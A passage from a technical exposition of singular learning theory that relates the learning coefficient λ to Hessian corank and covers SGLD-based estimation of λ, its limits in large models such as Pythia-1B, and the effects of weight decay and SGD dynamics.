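1. By a result called the splitting lemma, there are local coordinates u₁, …, uᵣ and v₁, …, v_c, all zero at the minimum, in which L = L(θ*) + ‖u‖² + R(v). The remainder R is never negative, and its first and second derivatives vanish at the minimum.
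2. If ‖u‖² + R(v) is below ε, both terms are below ε. Conversely, it is enough for both to be below ε/2. V(ε) therefore shrinks like the volume where ‖u‖² < ε times the volume where R < ε, so λ = r/2 + λ_R, where λ_R is the learning coefficient of R.
3. A volume cannot grow as ε shrinks, so λ_R is at least 0.
4. R has no third-order terms, because they would change sign with v and make R negative on one side. So R is at most a constant times ‖v‖⁴ near the minimum. The volume where R < ε is then at least a constant times ε^(c/4), so λ_R is at most c/4.

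Together these give

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + c/4

Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove the lower limit this way in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. λ reaches the lower limit exactly when R is zero near the minimum, which is the Morse–Bott case. λ reaches the upper limit if R rises at fourth order in every direction, as x⁴ + y⁴ does, but it can also do so in other cases, such as x²y². A non-degenerate minimum has λ = p/2, so each zero eigenvalue lowers λ by 1/4 to 1/2 on average.

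The upper limit on λ can fail for losses that are not analytic. The function |v|³ has corank 1 and λ = 1/3, which is above the limit of 1/4. The expected loss of a ReLU network also rises at third order when the network has one more neuron than its teacher.

Muta and Imaizumi calculate λ at three global minima of a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and no biases. All three compute the same function, which needs only one hidden neuron. They differ in the weights of the spare neuron:

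| Spare neuron | Rank | Corank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| input weights zero, output weights not | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| output weights zero, input weights not | 21 | 5 | 10.5 |
| both zero | 12 | 14 | 7 |

At the first two minima, the loss is Morse–Bott and λ is half the rank. At the third, the remainder R behaves like ‖a‖²‖b‖², where a contains nine coordinates from the output weights and b contains two from the input weights. R is small mainly where b is small, so λ is half the rank plus 2/2 = 1. The third minimum therefore has a higher corank than the first but the same λ.

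### Which questions need λ

The corank limits the dimension of any smooth surface of critical points through θ* and determines whether the Hessian there has the inverse that Newton's method needs. If the Hessian is singular, how badly the method performs depends on the higher-order terms, which the corank does not describe. On y⁴, each Newton step reduces y by only a third, whereas near a non-degenerate minimum the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.

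The corank also shows whether the Laplace approximation applies. This method estimates the integral of exp(−nL) near a minimum by replacing L with its second-order Taylor polynomial, which gives

exp(−nL(θ*)) (2π/n)^(p/2) / √det H

The Laplace approximation divides by the square root of det H, so it is undefined when the corank is positive. In the Morse–Bott case, it still works if applied only in the directions perpendicular to the surface of minima. For other degenerate minima, this restriction gives the wrong power of n. For example, the integral of e^(−n(x² + y⁴)) shrinks like n^(−3/4), but applying the approximation to x alone gives n^(−1/2).

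These integrals matter in Bayesian learning, which weights every parameter setting by how well it explains the data. The result is a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior. If L is the negative log-likelihood per sample, Lau and colleagues give the negative logarithm of the integral near θ*, known as the free energy, as

nLₙ(θ*) + λ log n + smaller terms

where Lₙ is the loss on the n training samples and λ comes from the expected loss. Among minima with equal loss, the posterior therefore favours those with low λ. In the three-row example, small neighbourhoods of the first and second minima differ in posterior probability by a factor of about n^3.5, or 3 × 10¹⁰ for 1,000 samples, apart from constants. As *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, the λ of a larger region is the smallest local λ within it, so a few very degenerate points can dominate.

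Watanabe showed that if the network can represent the true distribution, the expected excess error of Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n. The corank alone gives only a range for this error.

Muta and Imaizumi extend the connection to other training methods by bounding the difference between training and expected loss near a global minimum. The bound contains a term proportional to √(λ/n). However, their proof first derives the bound with the rank and then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large. The bound therefore doesn't need λ and is at least as sharp with the rank.

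### Estimating λ by sampling

An exact calculation of λ requires a change of coordinates that turns the loss into a product of powers. Such coordinates always exist for analytic losses, but finding them is impractical for most networks. Lau and colleagues instead draw random parameter settings near the trained ones, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

where β = 1/log n, and γ sets how strongly the second term pulls the samples towards θ*. The estimate is

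λ̂ = nβ (average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(θ*))

This works because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ and the pull is weak, the excess loss of a sample has density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ gives λ.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, adds the pull towards θ* and then adds random noise:

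change in θ = −(s/2)[nβ∇L_batch(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + √s × (standard normal noise)

where s is the step size. On deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, the estimates closely matched known values of λ. Lau and colleagues also applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower estimates and better test accuracy. The true λ of ResNet18 is unknown, so only comparisons between its estimates are meaningful.

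Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five samplers on deep linear networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, at minima where λ is known from theory. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter, worked over a wider range of step sizes. In smaller networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, SGLD was accurate at typical minima but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones.

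Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate values without an obvious warning, so a bad step size can be hard to detect when the true λ is unknown. According to *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), researchers using this kind of sampling choose its settings mainly by checking plots of the loss to see that it levels off without large spikes. Theory also does not guarantee that the samplers converge. The usual proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, but the loss of a linear network with N weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N, whose gradient grows too fast when N is above 1.

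### What the estimate measures in a language model

The pull towards θ* also makes the estimate depend on a threshold. For a quadratic loss whose Hessian has eigenvalues h₁, …, hₚ, the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + γ/(nβ))

An eigenvalue far above γ/(nβ) adds almost 1/2, and one far below it adds almost nothing. The estimate is therefore about half of a numerical rank with a gradual cutoff.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured how much this matters in the language model Pythia-1B. They studied its 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks at 154 points in training, as the model predicted closing brackets in strings of nested brackets. With the usual settings, SGLD moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this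 almost entirely determined the samples.

Ji and colleagues kept only samples that preserved the predictions, for example by limiting the drop in accuracy to two percentage points. They also evaluated the quadratic formula using the eigenvalues. Its result grew roughly as the 0.6th power of nβ/γ as that ratio rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶. At 10⁴, fourth-order terms changed the estimate by a median of 0.032%.

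The estimate rose because the spectrum has no gap, so a lower threshold always admits more eigenvalues. If the volume law held at this scale, the estimate would level off at λ. The fourth-order correction was tiny, so close to the trained weights the estimate contained almost no information beyond the curvature. Higher-order terms may still matter for λ, which is defined in the limit of small ε.

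Muta and Imaizumi suggest the reverse, using 2λ̂ as an upper limit on how many eigenvalues to treat as non-zero. In their tests on small GELU networks with three inputs, the number of large eigenvalues was roughly within this limit. The results for ReLU networks were unclear, as might be expected, because their theorem requires an analytic loss. The method also requires estimates that are not too low, and SGLD does not guarantee this at very degenerate points.

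### Reading single directions

Examining one direction at a time takes less computation. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) does this using the Fisher matrix F, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to its parameters. If the loss rises like t^(2k) at distance t from a minimum along a direction u, then uᵀFu grows like t^(2(k−1)), so k can be calculated from its growth rate. A direction that acts independently of the others contributes 1/(2k) to λ. For x² + y⁴, the x-direction contributes 1/2 and the y-direction 1/4.

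*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) turns this into a test of a single trained network. A detector first picks out a direction the network seems to have stopped using, typically one where a layer's inputs or gradients hardly vary. The test then moves the weights along that direction and fits the growth rate of uᵀFu. Exact symmetries contribute nothing to λ, and along many of them uᵀFu stays close to zero. But if the symmetry moves the weights along a curve, as rotating an attention head's queries and keys does, a straight step along its tangent makes uᵀFu grow at the same rate as for k = 2, and only the much smaller size of uᵀFu reveals the symmetry.

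Where theory predicts a value for k, the test's estimates are close to it. In linear networks with three, four and five weight matrices, the test estimated k as 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. In image transformers trained from scratch on 100 classes of ImageNet, its estimates for neurons that weight decay had switched off were 3.00 with a squared-ReLU activation and about 2.0 with GELU.

However, knowing k for each direction separately is not enough to find λ. In the three-row example, if the spare neuron's input and output weights both grow from zero, the loss rises like t⁴. This gives k = 2 and a contribution of 1/4, but the neuron adds 1 to λ. Finding λ also requires knowing how the sets of minima cross. Shirodkar acknowledges this and gives an exact method for wide linear networks, but only up to three layers. The test also covers only directions that a detector has proposed, so it can miss others.

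Shirodkar also compared several low-compute estimates with sampled values of λ. The best was a sum of the same form as the quadratic formula above, which doesn't use k and had a rank correlation of 0.82 for feedforward blocks. An estimate from the number of dead neurons, which does use k, reached 0.71, but across only seven models. A simple count of ranks or dead units reached 0.29. These comparisons support using low-compute estimates to approximate the curvature part of λ̂. The evidence for reading higher-order behaviour comes from cases where the answer is already known from theory.

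*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume directly rather than the exponent, which takes far fewer samples than SGLD. Unlike λ, the volume at a fixed ε changes with the choice of coordinates.

### Weight decay and unfinished training

One objection is that exact degeneracy rarely occurs in practice. Weight decay makes most zero eigenvalues slightly positive, and training usually stops before it reaches a critical point. Lau and colleagues add that degenerate parameter settings have zero volume even in theory.

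Learning depends on the volume around such points at the levels of error that the data can resolve. The function x² + ωy² with ω = 10⁻⁴, on the same square as before, has an exact λ of 1. But when ε is well above 10⁻⁴, the second term hardly matters, and the area where the function is below ε is about 4√ε, as if λ were 1/2. A posterior based on n samples spreads over settings with excess loss of about 1/n, so with far fewer than 10,000 samples it behaves as if the minimum were degenerate.

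In Bayesian terms, weight decay is a prior whose total weight stays fixed as data accumulate, so its strength per sample falls like 1/n and the λ of the original loss still applies. If the strength per sample, ω, instead stays fixed as n grows, the objection is correct in the limit. Weight decay can also push networks towards degeneracy, as when it switched off neurons in Shirodkar's transformers. Lau and colleagues found lower estimates of λ in ResNet18 when weight decay was stronger.

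If training is unfinished, one can replace the loss with the divergence between the trained network's predictions and those of the same network with altered weights, as Ji and colleagues do. The trained weights are then an exact minimum whenever training stops. However, the degeneracy of this minimum describes how the network represents its current function, not the original loss at a critical point.

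A harder problem is that λ predicts where a Bayesian posterior concentrates, but stochastic gradient descent may end elsewhere. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* compares the two on losses with one or two parameters. In one case, a line of minima led to a more degenerate point. When the loss had curvature across the line, gradient noise pushed the weights off it, and they drifted to the more degenerate point, where the posterior also concentrates. When that curvature was zero, the weights stayed stuck on the line. In these models, the variance of the gradient noise near a minimum is proportional to the Hessian, so to leading order no noise moves the weights in kernel directions.
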